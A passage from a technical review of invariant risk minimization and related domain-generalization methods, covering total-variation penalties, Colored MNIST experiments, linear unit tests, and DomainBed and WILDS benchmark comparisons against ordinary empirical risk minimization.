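The *total variation* of a function adds up the sizes of all its changes. In image processing, minimizing it removes noise while keeping sharp edges, whereas minimizing the squared changes tends to blur them. Lai and Wang interpret the IRMv1 penalty as the squared version, with the risk as the function and the classifier as its variable. They propose the absolute version instead. For $n$ environments with derivatives $g_e$, the two penalties are

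$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_e |g_e|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_e |g_e|\right)^2.$$

The two penalties are equal if all the derivatives have the same size. If one of two environments has a derivative of 0.1 and the other has 0, the first penalty is $0.005\lambda$ and the second is $0.0025\lambda$, so the new version is more lenient when the violation is concentrated in a few environments. Both penalties are zero for exactly the same predictors, including the non-invariant solution of the two-bit model, so the new version does not resolve the original difficulty.

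The new penalty is meant to make the risk piecewise constant, so that it changes less between environments. The supporting theorem assumes that the environments' classifiers fill a continuous region, but a handful of training environments gives only a handful of classifiers. The theory also assumes that the environment affects the risk only through the classifier and not through $\Phi$. Lai and Wang justify this by saying that $\Phi$ is the invariant feature extractor they intend to learn, which assumes what training is supposed to achieve.

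Their conditions for out-of-distribution generalization are demanding. The training environments, or an extension of them such as their linear combinations, must include every environment that can occur at test time. The penalty weight must also depend on $\Phi$, so that the average risk plus the penalty equals the worst-case risk. Such a weight exists in general, but calculating it requires knowing the worst-case risk.

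Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore train a second neural network, with parameters $\Psi$, to set the weight:

$$\min_\Phi \max_\Psi\ \left\{\frac1n\sum_e R_e + \lambda(\Psi, \Phi)\left(\frac1n\sum_e |g_e|\right)^2\right\}.$$

The squared term is never negative, so the maximization raises $\lambda$ as far as the second network allows. Nothing in the objective ties $\lambda$ to the worst-case risk. A theorem guarantees that training converges if the $k$-th step has length $1/k^p$ with $p > 1$. But steps that shrink this quickly cover a finite total distance (at most 1.65 for $p = 2$), so the parameters converge whether or not the solution is good.

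On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces where the task is to recognize smiles, Wang and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 76.3% for IRM, 77.5% with the absolute penalty and 79.5% when the learned weight is added. Their comparison does not include ERM. On house prices, Lai and Wang had found a test error of 0.82 for IRM and 0.44 for the absolute penalty, but ERM also reached 0.44.

The two papers report conflicting results for a variant for data without environment labels. ZIN, an earlier method, infers the environments from additional information such as the time of measurement. Minimax-TV is ZIN with the absolute penalty. The table gives mean test accuracies for CelebA and for a simulation whose stated settings are the same in both papers.

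| Task | ZIN, 2024 paper | Minimax-TV, 2024 paper | ZIN, 2025 paper | Minimax-TV, 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 74.0% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| CelebA | 76.7% | 83.7% | 71.6% | 68.8% |

The absolute penalty improves ZIN on both tasks in the first paper but worsens it on both in the second. The simulations almost certainly differed, because IRM with known environments scored 74.5% in the first and 86.7% in the second. Such differences between runs of nominally the same experiment are larger than most of the gains either paper reports for its new method.

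## Controlled experiments on synthetic data and coloured digits

When researchers construct the data themselves, they know which features are invariant and how well the best invariant predictor can do. If a method scores badly on such data, the cause is the method, its training or its settings, not a lack of invariant features in the dataset.

### Regression problems with known causes

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on a larger version of Example 1, with ten dimensions each for $X_1$ and $X_2$. Their eight setups combine three choices: whether a hidden variable influences all the others, whether the learner receives the features themselves or a rotated mixture of them, and whether the noise varies in the label or in the spurious features. They drew 1,000 samples from three training environments, with noise levels of 0.2, 2 and 5, and chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the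 noisiest one, so no data from a new environment influenced the choice.

IRM gave the most accurate estimates in all eight setups, both for the weights on the causes and for the weights on the spurious features, which should be zero. Its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the inputs, so its weights were small on the spurious features but badly wrong on the causes.

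These results depend on the size of the true weights. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, note that the original experiment set the weights of the best predictor to 1, although the IRM paper describes random weights. When they drew the weights at random in four setups, IRM did better than ERM in all four with a scale of 0.35 and worse in all four with a scale of 0.1.

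They suspect that IRMv1 works only when the true weights are close to its dummy classifier, the number 1. This explanation seems doubtful, because the dummy classifier multiplies the finished prediction, and the weights that produce that prediction can take any value. The strength of the penalty may matter more. If labels and predictions both shrink to a tenth, the squared error falls by a factor of 100 and the IRMv1 penalty by a factor of 10,000, so the same $\lambda$ has a hundredth of the effect relative to the risk. This is only a rough account, because the noise did not shrink in their experiment.

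A bachelor's thesis by van Lith (2022), *Can Invariant Risk Minimization resist the temptation of learning spurious correlations?*, varies how the second input relates to the label. The input can be unrelated to the label, share a hidden cause with it, be an effect of it, or both share a hidden cause with it and be an effect of it. When the label noise varied between environments, IRM came closer to the invariant rule than ERM did in all four cases, and its error was almost zero when the input and label only shared a hidden cause. When the input was an effect of the label, success depended strongly on the noise levels in the training environments. Van Lith fixed the main weights at 1 because with random weights the methods needed many more samples and training steps to give the same results.

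### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues' second experiment became the standard test for IRM and its successors. It uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and constructs each example as follows:

1. Assign the label 0 to the digits 0 to 4 and the label 1 to the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the digit green if the label is now 0 and red if it is 1, but use the wrong colour with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

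Each training environment has 25,000 images of 14 by 14 pixels. Digit shape is the invariant feature, and a rule that follows it perfectly is 75% accurate in every environment. Colour predicts the label better in training, with an average accuracy of 85%, but its accuracy is only 10% in the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on these images and averaged the results over ten runs.

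| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best invariant rule, in theory | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

IRM recovers most of the test accuracy that ERM loses. Its test accuracy is still 6 points below the greyscale network's and is lower than its own training accuracy, so it probably still uses colour to some extent. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's score. The curves for the three environments were closer together under IRM than under ERM, but they separated at extreme scores, which Arjovsky and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples there.

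Because the flips are random, a rule based on the image can exceed 85% accuracy in training only by chance or by memorizing individual images. ERM reached 87.4%, so the network had memorized some of the labels.

High test accuracy on this task does not prove that a method has found an invariant predictor in IRM's sense. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that methods that match the distribution of the features given the label could do just as well here, because neither the mix of digits nor the proportion of labels changes between environments. This stability also suits V-REx, MRI-v1 and Fishr. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), spectral decoupling, a method that penalizes large network outputs, did significantly better than ERM on data pooled from both training environments, so it needed no information about environments.

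Testing on one reversed environment is also a weak check because a network that had somehow learned to read the colours backwards would reach 90% accuracy, well above the invariant optimum. Testing at several rates of agreement between colour and label would reveal such a network, since only a rule that ignores colour has the same accuracy at all of them.

### How researchers chose λ and its schedule

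Arjovsky and colleagues do not explain in the paper or its appendix how they chose $\lambda$ for Colored MNIST. According to Kamath and colleagues, the IRMv1 settings were those with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. The test environment therefore influenced the published result.

This information is valuable because accuracy in the training environments alone favours the wrong settings. On new images from those environments, a network that follows colour is right 85% of the time, while one that follows the digit is right only 75% of the time. Choosing $\lambda$ by this accuracy therefore favours a value at which IRMv1 behaves like ERM. Choosing it by the minimum accuracy over all three environments favours networks that don't rely on colour, since a colour-based network scores at most about 17% on this measure and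 a network with constant output scores 50%.

Later work kept this way of choosing settings. *Gradient Starvation* says the task assumes, by design, access to the test environment for tuning every method. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) says it is standard for Colored MNIST to select models on validation images from the test environment, and adds that its own search ranges, like those of previous work, came from looking at test performance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this description. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) searches over six pretraining lengths and five penalty weights, and also selects its final model on data with the test distribution.

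In their work on sample complexity, Ahuja and colleagues instead chose $\lambda$ using validation data from the training environments. According to van Lith's summary, IRM still did better than ERM on every variant of Colored MNIST except the one with covariate shift, where the two were similar. But Ahuja and colleagues searched only between $\lambda$ = 10,000 and 100,000 and kept the original schedule, in which the large penalty begins after 190 steps. Their search excluded values small enough to turn IRMv1 into ERM, so the test data used to choose the original settings may still have helped indirectly.

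### Replication and collapse

The independent reimplementation *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* came close to the published figures after many trials, with over 70% accuracy in training and over 60% in the test. Training remained unstable, and the results depended on the random seed.

The most common failure occurred when the penalty was too heavy relative to the risk. The network then gave the same output for every image, accuracy stayed at 50% in all environments, and training could not recover. When the penalty was too light, the network behaved like ERM, with over 80% accuracy in training and about 10% in the test. The programmer stopped training once accuracy was acceptable in all environments, including the test environment. According to the documentation, this is bad practice, but the programmer could not find a principled stopping rule that used only the training environments.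 A separate validation environment would solve the problem but would require at least four environments in total.

Huh and Baidya saw the same collapse on Colored MNIST as on their shape-and-texture images. On both of their versions of the task, IRMv1 with the plain penalty had a training and test risk of 0.69, the same as the zero predictor. On the version with more label noise, the augmented Lagrangian method lowered the training risk to 0.62, but the test risk was still 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the oracle.

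The shape of the objective is one reason for the difficulty. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) plots IRMv1, V-REx and spectral decoupling for a two-bit model and finds that the objective often increases along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one. Still, several studies have found that starting from ERM works better in practice.

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* trains IRM with ERM for the first 400 of 600 steps and suggests that such pretraining can replace more delicate penalty schedules. Lowering the learning rate after pretraining also made its experiments more stable. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, IRMv1 improved when the optimizer discarded its history at the end of pretraining. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) compares large and small batches, using a penalty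 weight of one million for both. With large batches, it follows the original schedule of 190 warm-up epochs (passes through the data) out of 500. With small batches, it could cut the warm-up to 50 epochs out of 200 without losing accuracy. These changes make training easier, but each adds a setting that someone has to choose without seeing the new environment.

### Changing one property of the data at a time

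In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) changed the construction of Colored MNIST step by step. In most of their image experiments, they trained for 500 steps and raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 10,000 after step 100. They did not retune the settings for each variant, so their results show how IRMv1 responds to changes in the data rather than how well it can perform when tuned.

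The first experiment varied the difference between the two training environments. With the average rate of wrong colours fixed at 20%, IRMv1 did better than ERM whenever the rates differed, and better than chance once they were 5 percentage points apart. As the difference grew, test accuracy approached the 70.6% achieved by a greyscale network. This fits the theory, because the penalty responds only to relations that change between environments.

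They then made the digit less reliable as well, by using different rates of label noise in the two training environments while keeping the colour rates at 20% and 10%. When the label noise differed by 5 percentage points, IRMv1's test accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 66.2% when the noise was equal. When it differed by 10 points, the same as the difference in colour, accuracy was close to 50%. With larger differences, accuracy fell towards the level of ERM.

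IRMv1 thus seems to favour whichever feature is more stable, even if that feature is not perfectly invariant. This supports Arjovsky and colleagues' prediction that small violations of the assumptions should cause only small errors. It also means that IRMv1 can favour a spurious feature if that feature varies less between the training environments than the relation the model is meant to learn.

The next table gives test accuracies for some of their other variants.

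| Change to the data | ERM | IRMv1 | Greyscale network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (two classes) | 19.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Five classes | 41.0% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| Ten classes | 39.2% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| Colour wrong 45% and 35% of the time | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| No label noise | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% |

When colour was a weaker signal than the digit, IRMv1 matched the greyscale network but ERM did not, even though the best possible rule was to follow the digit. ERM's training accuracy was 81.5%, above the 75% that this rule can reach, so memorized labels again account for part of the result.

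Without label noise, IRMv1 did slightly worse than ERM, although Choe and colleagues trained it for 20 times as many steps. They suggest that the difference between the colour rates was too small compared with the very strong signal from the digit. Kamath and colleagues' later analysis offers another explanation, since in their model IRMv1 can accept a predictor that uses colour exactly when the digit is reliable.

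The decline with more classes is harder to explain. Each class adds an output whose score the dummy classifier can rescale, and Choe and colleagues suspect that the penalty does not weight these outputs properly. With ten classes, IRMv1 had a training accuracy of 83.4%. A rule based on the digit alone can reach only 75%, so IRMv1 must have used colour, memorized labels, or both.

Adding training environments did not improve test accuracy. With the rates of wrong colours spread between 10% and 30%, accuracy was 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three and 68.4% with ten. There is no theoretical reason to expect an improvement, because there is only one spurious feature and two environments are enough to expose it. Choe and colleagues suggest that accuracy declined slightly because the average difference between environments was smaller.

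Choe and colleagues also ran the experiment on text, using sentences with positive or negative sentiment from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2). They again flipped a quarter of the labels, and in place of colour they ended each sentence with a full stop or an exclamation mark. The punctuation matched the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test. With a simple classifier that averages word vectors, ERM reached 30.4% accuracy in the test and IRMv1 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained on sentences without the added marks (61.5%). From 50 candidate settings, they chose the one whose lowest accuracy over three sets of held-out sentences was highest. One of these sets had the reversed punctuation, so test data influenced this result too.

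### Six linear unit tests

A method that works should also pass tests that are much simpler than images. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, propose three linear problems, each with five invariant and five spurious dimensions:

- The *regression* is another enlarged version of Example 1.
- In *cows and camels*, the animal features determine the label exactly but are a hundred times smaller than the background features, which agree with the label 95% to 99% of the time. Using the animal features requires large weights, which gradient descent is slow to learn.
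- In *small margin*, the invariant features separate the classes by a narrow margin. The spurious features separate them by a wide one, in a direction that differs between environments.

Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which a fixed rotation mixes all the inputs. Every environment has 10,000 training examples. In the test data, Aubin and colleagues shuffle the spurious features between examples, so only a predictor that ignores them can reach the lowest error. Their oracle is ERM trained on data shuffled the same way.

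Each error below is an average over the three environments in their main comparison. Regression rows give the mean squared error, and the other rows give the share of wrong answers.

| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | AND-mask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 13.4 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Regression, scrambled | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels | 42% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
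| Cows and camels, scrambled | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Small margin | 48% | 49% | 47% | 34% | 0% |
| Small margin, scrambled | 48% | 49% | 48% | 47% | 0% |

No method comes close to the oracle on the classification problems. IRMv1 and the AND-mask do well on the regression problem, while IGA does worse than ERM. The IGA result agrees with the calculation for Example 1, where a strong IGA penalty leads to the rule that uses only the spurious feature.

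The AND-mask's good result is more surprising, because in Example 1 the mask allows updates that increase the weight on $X_2$. It succeeds here because one training environment has almost no noise. The oracle's errors fit environments with standard deviations of 0.1, 1.5 and 2 (the paper gives these numbers as variances). In a one-dimensional version of the problem, the best weight on $X_2$ in the quietest environment is about 0.01. Once the weight exceeds this value, that environment's gradient changes sign and a strict mask blocks any further increase. With the noise levels of Example 1, the same mechanism would allow a weight of about 0.91.

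When Aubin and colleagues increased the number of environments, both IRMv1 and the AND-mask approached the optimum on the small-margin problem at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. This matches the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues derived for Gaussian features with equal variances. Scrambling did not affect IRMv1, but it made the AND-mask fail, because the AND-mask compares the signs of individual weights and a rotation changes what each weight represents. On cows and camels, ERM remained better than both methods at every number of environments.

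Aubin and colleagues chose each method's settings by running 20 random trials and keeping the one with the lowest error on validation data from the training environments. This is a fair rule when no data from the new environment is available, but it favours settings that let a method use spurious features. The results therefore depend on the selection rule as well as the method, and some of the failures might disappear under the selection rule usually used for Colored MNIST.

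Fish was not part of this comparison. Its main controlled test is CdSprites-N, the synthetic colour-and-shape task on which it far outperformed ERM.

### Why networks that fit their training data can escape the penalties

In their discussion of cows and camels, Aubin and colleagues warn that a predictor with many spurious dimensions may reach zero training error using only those, and that a penalty based on training error may then not rule it out. The problem is more serious for large neural networks, because they can reach zero training error by memorizing the data.

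Let $z_i$ be the network's score for example $i$, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. For two classes and cross-entropy, the derivative that IRMv1 squares is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, s(-z_i), \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If every training example has a score of 5, the derivative is about −0.033. Squaring it and multiplying by a penalty weight of 100,000 gives a penalty of 112. At a score of 10, the penalty is only 0.02. The penalty approaches zero as the network becomes more confident in the training labels, whether that confidence comes from the digit, its colour or memorising the examples.

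The problem also affects gradient matching. The gradient of the cross-entropy for each example contains the prediction error as a factor, so it vanishes when the network fits that example perfectly. If the network fits every training example, the average gradients that IGA and Fish compare are zero in every environment, and so are the gradient variances that Fishr compares. The Hessian of the last layer vanishes too, because it depends on how far the predicted probabilities are from 0 and 1. The training risks that V-REx compares are also all zero. A penalty computed from these quantities therefore cannot distinguish an invariant predictor from a spurious one.

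Random label noise does not prevent this. It slows fitting, but a network can still memorize the flipped labels. In Colored MNIST, ERM's training accuracy shows that memorization began within about 500 steps. When Choe and colleagues trained ERM ten times longer on the five-class variant, it reached 95.2% training accuracy, although no rule based on digit and colour can exceed 85%. IRMv1 may therefore work on Colored MNIST partly because most experiments use short training runs, so the penalty takes effect before the network has memorized the labels.

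Arjovsky and colleagues had hoped that invariance could sometimes help when data are scarce and the model has more parameters than it needs, as one character suggests in the dialogue that closes their paper. This may be true of exact invariance in the whole population, but it does not follow that IRMv1 helps on a finite sample.

*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) shows theoretically that IRM degenerates to ERM when the network overfits. It also reports that IRM methods which do well in the usual experiments deteriorate significantly with a slightly larger model or less training data. It therefore estimates the penalty from a posterior distribution over classifiers, which weights each classifier by how plausible it is given the data, instead of from a single fitted classifier. A perfect fit by one classifier is weak evidence when few examples support it, and the posterior can take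 that uncertainty into account.

SparseIRM, a baseline in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, uses a sparsity constraint to reduce the network's capacity for spurious features. The comparison used a reimplementation because SparseIRM's official code was not public at the time.

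## Benchmark results against ordinary training

Researchers know which feature is spurious in Colored MNIST because they put it there, but with photographs, tissue slides or product reviews, nobody knows in advance which features are spurious, or whether any of them change between environments. Researchers can still measure whether a method predicts better in a new environment than a network trained by ERM with the same care. The DomainBed and WILDS benchmarks make this comparison possible.

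### DomainBed

Papers on domain generalization used to differ in their datasets, networks and tuning, which made their scores hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) therefore tested 14 algorithms, including ERM, IRM and V-REx, under the same conditions on seven image datasets.

| Dataset | Environments | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time | 70,000 | 2 |
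| Rotated MNIST | Six angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera traps at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from quick drawings to photographs | 586,575 | 345 |

The last five datasets are called real because their environments differ in unknown ways. Each environment is held out once for testing while the algorithm trains on the others, and the score is the average over these tests. On the real datasets, every algorithm starts from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

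Every algorithm had the same tuning budget of 20 random hyperparameter combinations for each test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so their standard errors include randomness from both tuning and training. In total, they trained 58,000 networks.

They compare three rules for model selection, the choice among the 20 candidates:

- *Training-environment validation* sets aside 20% of each training environment and picks the network with the highest accuracy on those images. It assumes that the new environment resembles the training environments.
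- *Leave-one-out validation* omits each training environment in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted ones, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that the new environment comes from the same population of environments.
- *Test-environment validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on a sample from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They limit its advantage by letting it see only the final state of each of the 20 networks.

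"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that an algorithm is incomplete without a selection rule, because choosing the strength of a penalty also requires an assumption about the new environment. The table gives the accuracies of ERM and IRM in percent, with standard errors. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset | ERM, training-environment validation | IRM, training-environment validation | ERM, test-environment validation | IRM, test-environment validation |
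|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 57.8 ± 0.2 | 67.7 ± 1.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 97.8 ± 0.1 | 97.5 ± 0.2 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 77.6 ± 0.3 | 76.9 ± 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 84.5 ± 1.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 0.5 | 63.0 ± 2.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 53.0 ± 0.3 | 50.5 ± 0.7 |
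| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 41.3 ± 0.1 | 28.0 ± 5.1 |
| All seven | 66.6 | 65.4 | 68.7 | 66.9 |
| Five real datasets | 63.3 | 61.6 | 65.0 | 60.6 |

IRM's average is lower under both rules, and also under leave-one-out validation (62.0% against 63.2%). With training-environment validation, most of the gap comes from DomainNet, without which IRM would be about a quarter of a point behind. DomainNet has 345 classes, and Choe and colleagues found that IRMv1 gets worse as the number of classes grows. This may not explain the gap, because V-REx and a method that gives more weight to the environments with the highest risk also lose about 7 points on DomainNet, and neither uses IRM's dummy classifier.

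With test-environment validation, IRM scores 10 points higher than ERM on Colored MNIST but lower on all six other datasets. In an earlier version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) reported a slightly higher average for IRM than for ERM with the same validation method (69.2% against 68.9%). That lead also came from Colored MNIST, since on the five real datasets IRM averaged 63.2% and ERM 65.3%.

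A method that includes ERM as a special case should not do worse than ERM if tuning works well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the algorithms they tested have settings that make them behave like ERM, such as a penalty weight of zero. IRM's lower scores therefore suggest that the 20 random trials often included no such setting, or that the selection rule did not choose it.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* mainly concludes that no algorithm beat carefully tuned empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than one point on average. In the paper's own table, however, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-out validation. The paper reports that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level, and advises practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

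The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on the real datasets by 3.7 points, and augmenting the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes added 0.5. On four datasets with earlier published results, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM averaged 81.9%, against 81.6% for the best published competitor on each dataset. Some of those competitors used the smaller network, so a better baseline might have matched the gains that researchers had credited to their algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that their negative result holds only for the setting they tested.

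### How the selection rule affects Colored MNIST

The Colored MNIST scores in DomainBed differ greatly from those in the original IRM experiment, where ERM reached only 17.1% in the reversed environment. DomainBed averages over three choices of test environment, and colour misleads ERM in only one of them. In the other two, colour barely predicts the label in the pooled training images, so ERM learns the digit. Colour matches the label in 45% of those images when the test environment is the one with 90% agreement between colour and label, and in 50% when it is the one with 80% agreement.

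Ramé and colleagues report results for each environment. With training-environment validation, ERM scored 10.0% in the reversed environment and 71.7% and 72.9% in the other two, for an average of 51.5%. With test-environment validation, its score in the reversed environment rose to 28.7%. If IRM did as well as ERM in the other two environments, its average of 67.7% implies about 58% in the reversed one. The 10-point difference in the main table would then correspond to about 30 points in the only environment where relying on the spurious feature hurts accuracy.

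In that case, Fishr, V-REx and IGA all scored about 10%, the same as ERM, when the selection rule used only training environments. Selecting by accuracy in those environments favours networks that follow colour, as it does when choosing $\lambda$ for IRMv1.

Leave-one-out validation does even worse, for a different reason. With only two training environments, holding one out leaves IRM with no second environment for comparison. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, a network trained on either learns a colour rule that is usually wrong in the other, whereas an untrained network is right half the time. Leave-one-out validation may therefore select settings that barely train the network. ERM's average of 36.7% fits this explanation, since it equals the average of 50%, 50% and 10%.

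Ramé and colleagues defend test-environment validation, arguing that the right penalty strength depends on whether the spurious correlations still help in the new environment, which only data from that environment can show. They add that, in practice, a user would label some examples before deploying a model.

A user who can choose a model using labelled examples from the new environment no longer faces the problem that domain generalization sets out to solve, and could also train on those examples. DomainBed uses 20% of the new environment for this validation, which is about 500 images for an average environment in PACS and nearly 20,000 in DomainNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried a smaller validation set, but the results varied too much to be usable. Scores obtained this way therefore measure what a method can achieve when a fair number of labels from the new environment are already available.

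### WILDS

The environments in DomainBed are partly artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few, and they suggest hospitals and cities as better tests. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets with shifts of this kind, in consultation with specialists in each field. It included a dataset only if ERM did much worse under the shift.

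Accuracy may drop in a new environment simply because that environment is harder. To check for this, the researchers trained a second model on a mixture of training and test environments, where they had enough data, and scored it on the test environments. On microscope images of cells from different experimental batches, for example, this model reached 39.8% accuracy, while ordinary training without the new batches reached 29.9%, so the same kind of network could perform better on those batches.

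Koh and colleagues used a separate group of environments to select models, including to choose the strength of IRM's penalty and when to stop training. In the camera-trap data, the training, validation and test photographs all come from different cameras. This approach needs no labels from the test environments, yet still favors models that perform well in unfamiliar ones.

The next table compares ERM and IRM on the nine datasets with results for both. Higher is better, and the parentheses give standard deviations between runs. DomainBed instead reports standard errors, which are smaller for the same spread.

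| Dataset and task | Environments | Measure | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species | 323 cameras | F1 score, averaged over species | 31.0 (1.3) | 15.1 (4.9) |
| Camelyon17, tumours | 5 hospitals | Accuracy | 70.3 (6.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| RxRx1, genetic changes in cells | 51 batches | Accuracy | 29.9 (0.4) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| OGB-MolPCBA, molecular properties | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | Average precision | 27.2 (0.3) | 15.6 (0.3) |
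| CivilComments, toxic comments | 16 demographic categories | Accuracy in the worst group | 56.0 (3.6) | 66.3 (2.1) |
| FMoW, land use from satellites | 16 years, 5 regions | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.0 (1.4) |
| PovertyMap, wealth from satellites | 23 countries, urban and rural | Correlation in the worse of urban and rural areas | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) |
| Amazon, review ratings | 2,586 reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 (0.8) | 52.4 (0.8) |
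| Py150, code completion | 8,421 repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 67.9 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.2) |

IRM scored lower than ERM on eight of the nine datasets. On PovertyMap and Camelyon17, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so they mean little. On iWildCam, RxRx1 and the molecule dataset, IRM's scores were between 43% and 73% lower than ERM's.

The exception, CivilComments, is not a domain generalization task, because the demographic groups in the test also occur in training. It is difficult because some groups are rare. Koh and colleagues attribute IRM's gain to their implementation, which samples the rare groups more often. Results from Shi and colleagues support this, since a baseline that only reweights the data reached 66.2%, practically the same as IRM.

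A shortage of training environments may not fully explain IRM's poor benchmark results. Most DomainBed datasets leave only three environments for training, probably far fewer than the theorems require for images. But in WILDS, IRM fell furthest behind ordinary training on datasets with dozens, hundreds or thousands of environments.

When there are many environments, each may contain very little data. The molecule dataset averages fewer than four molecules per scaffold, so a separate gradient for each scaffold would be mostly noise. Scarce data cannot explain the result on RxRx1, where an experimental batch has about 2,500 images on average. Shi and colleagues suspect that large numbers of environments cause trouble for domain generalization methods, including their own.

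### Fish on both benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested Fish on six WILDS datasets, using the benchmark's settings and selection rule. They also reran ERM. Some of the published ERM scores they cite come from an earlier version of WILDS or use a different measure, so not all of those scores match the table above.

| Dataset | ERM, published | ERM, rerun | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
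| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| FMoW | 32.8 | 30.9 | 34.6 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 58.1 | 72.8 |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 25.1 | 22.0 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

"Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization" calls Fish the best algorithm overall, with the highest score on four datasets and a score similar to the best method's on the other two, Amazon and iWildCam. The scores are similar on Amazon but hardly on iWildCam, where Fish is 9 points below the published ERM score and 11 below CORAL.

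The gain on Camelyon17 is uncertain. ERM's accuracy in the rerun had a standard deviation of 12.1 points over ten runs. The published standard deviation for Fish is 0.07, which is probably a fraction, meaning 7 points. If so, the difference of 4.2 points is only about one standard error. The published deviations for four other datasets round to zero, possibly because they are also fractions, so they are little help in judging the reliability of the results.

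The largest gain is on CivilComments, where Fish needed no special sampling of rare groups. However, Fish takes one minibatch from each environment it visits, which gives small environments more weight than they have in pooled training. This could explain part of the improvement, since reweighting alone accounts for 10 of the 17 points between the published ERM score and Fish. The remaining 6.6 points may come from gradient matching or other differences in training.

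On FMoW, Shi and colleagues also ran Fish with minibatches that mixed the environments at random. Standard Fish reached 34.3% (standard deviation 0.6), the random version 33.4% (1.7) and ERM 31.7% (1.0). About two thirds of the improvement over ERM therefore remained when the inner loop no longer compared environments. But on OfficeHome, the whole improvement disappeared with random grouping. Standard Fish reached 68.6%, while the random version and ERM both reached 66.5%.

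On DomainBed, Shi and colleagues selected models with training-environment validation and reported an average of 67.1% for Fish. They compared this with ERM's score in the first version of the benchmark, 67.0%. Against ERM's score in the final version, 66.6%, the gain looks like half a point. The ERM score therefore changed by 0.4 points between versions, more than the 0.1-point improvement they originally reported.

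Fish's clearest gain over ERM was on DomainNet, where it scored 42.7% ± 0.2, compared with ERM's 41.2% ± 0.2 in the first version and 40.9% ± 0.1 in the final one. On Terra Incognita, Fish scored lower than ERM did in either version, although the difference from ERM's final score is within the standard error. On Colored MNIST, Fish scored 51.6%, no better than ERM.

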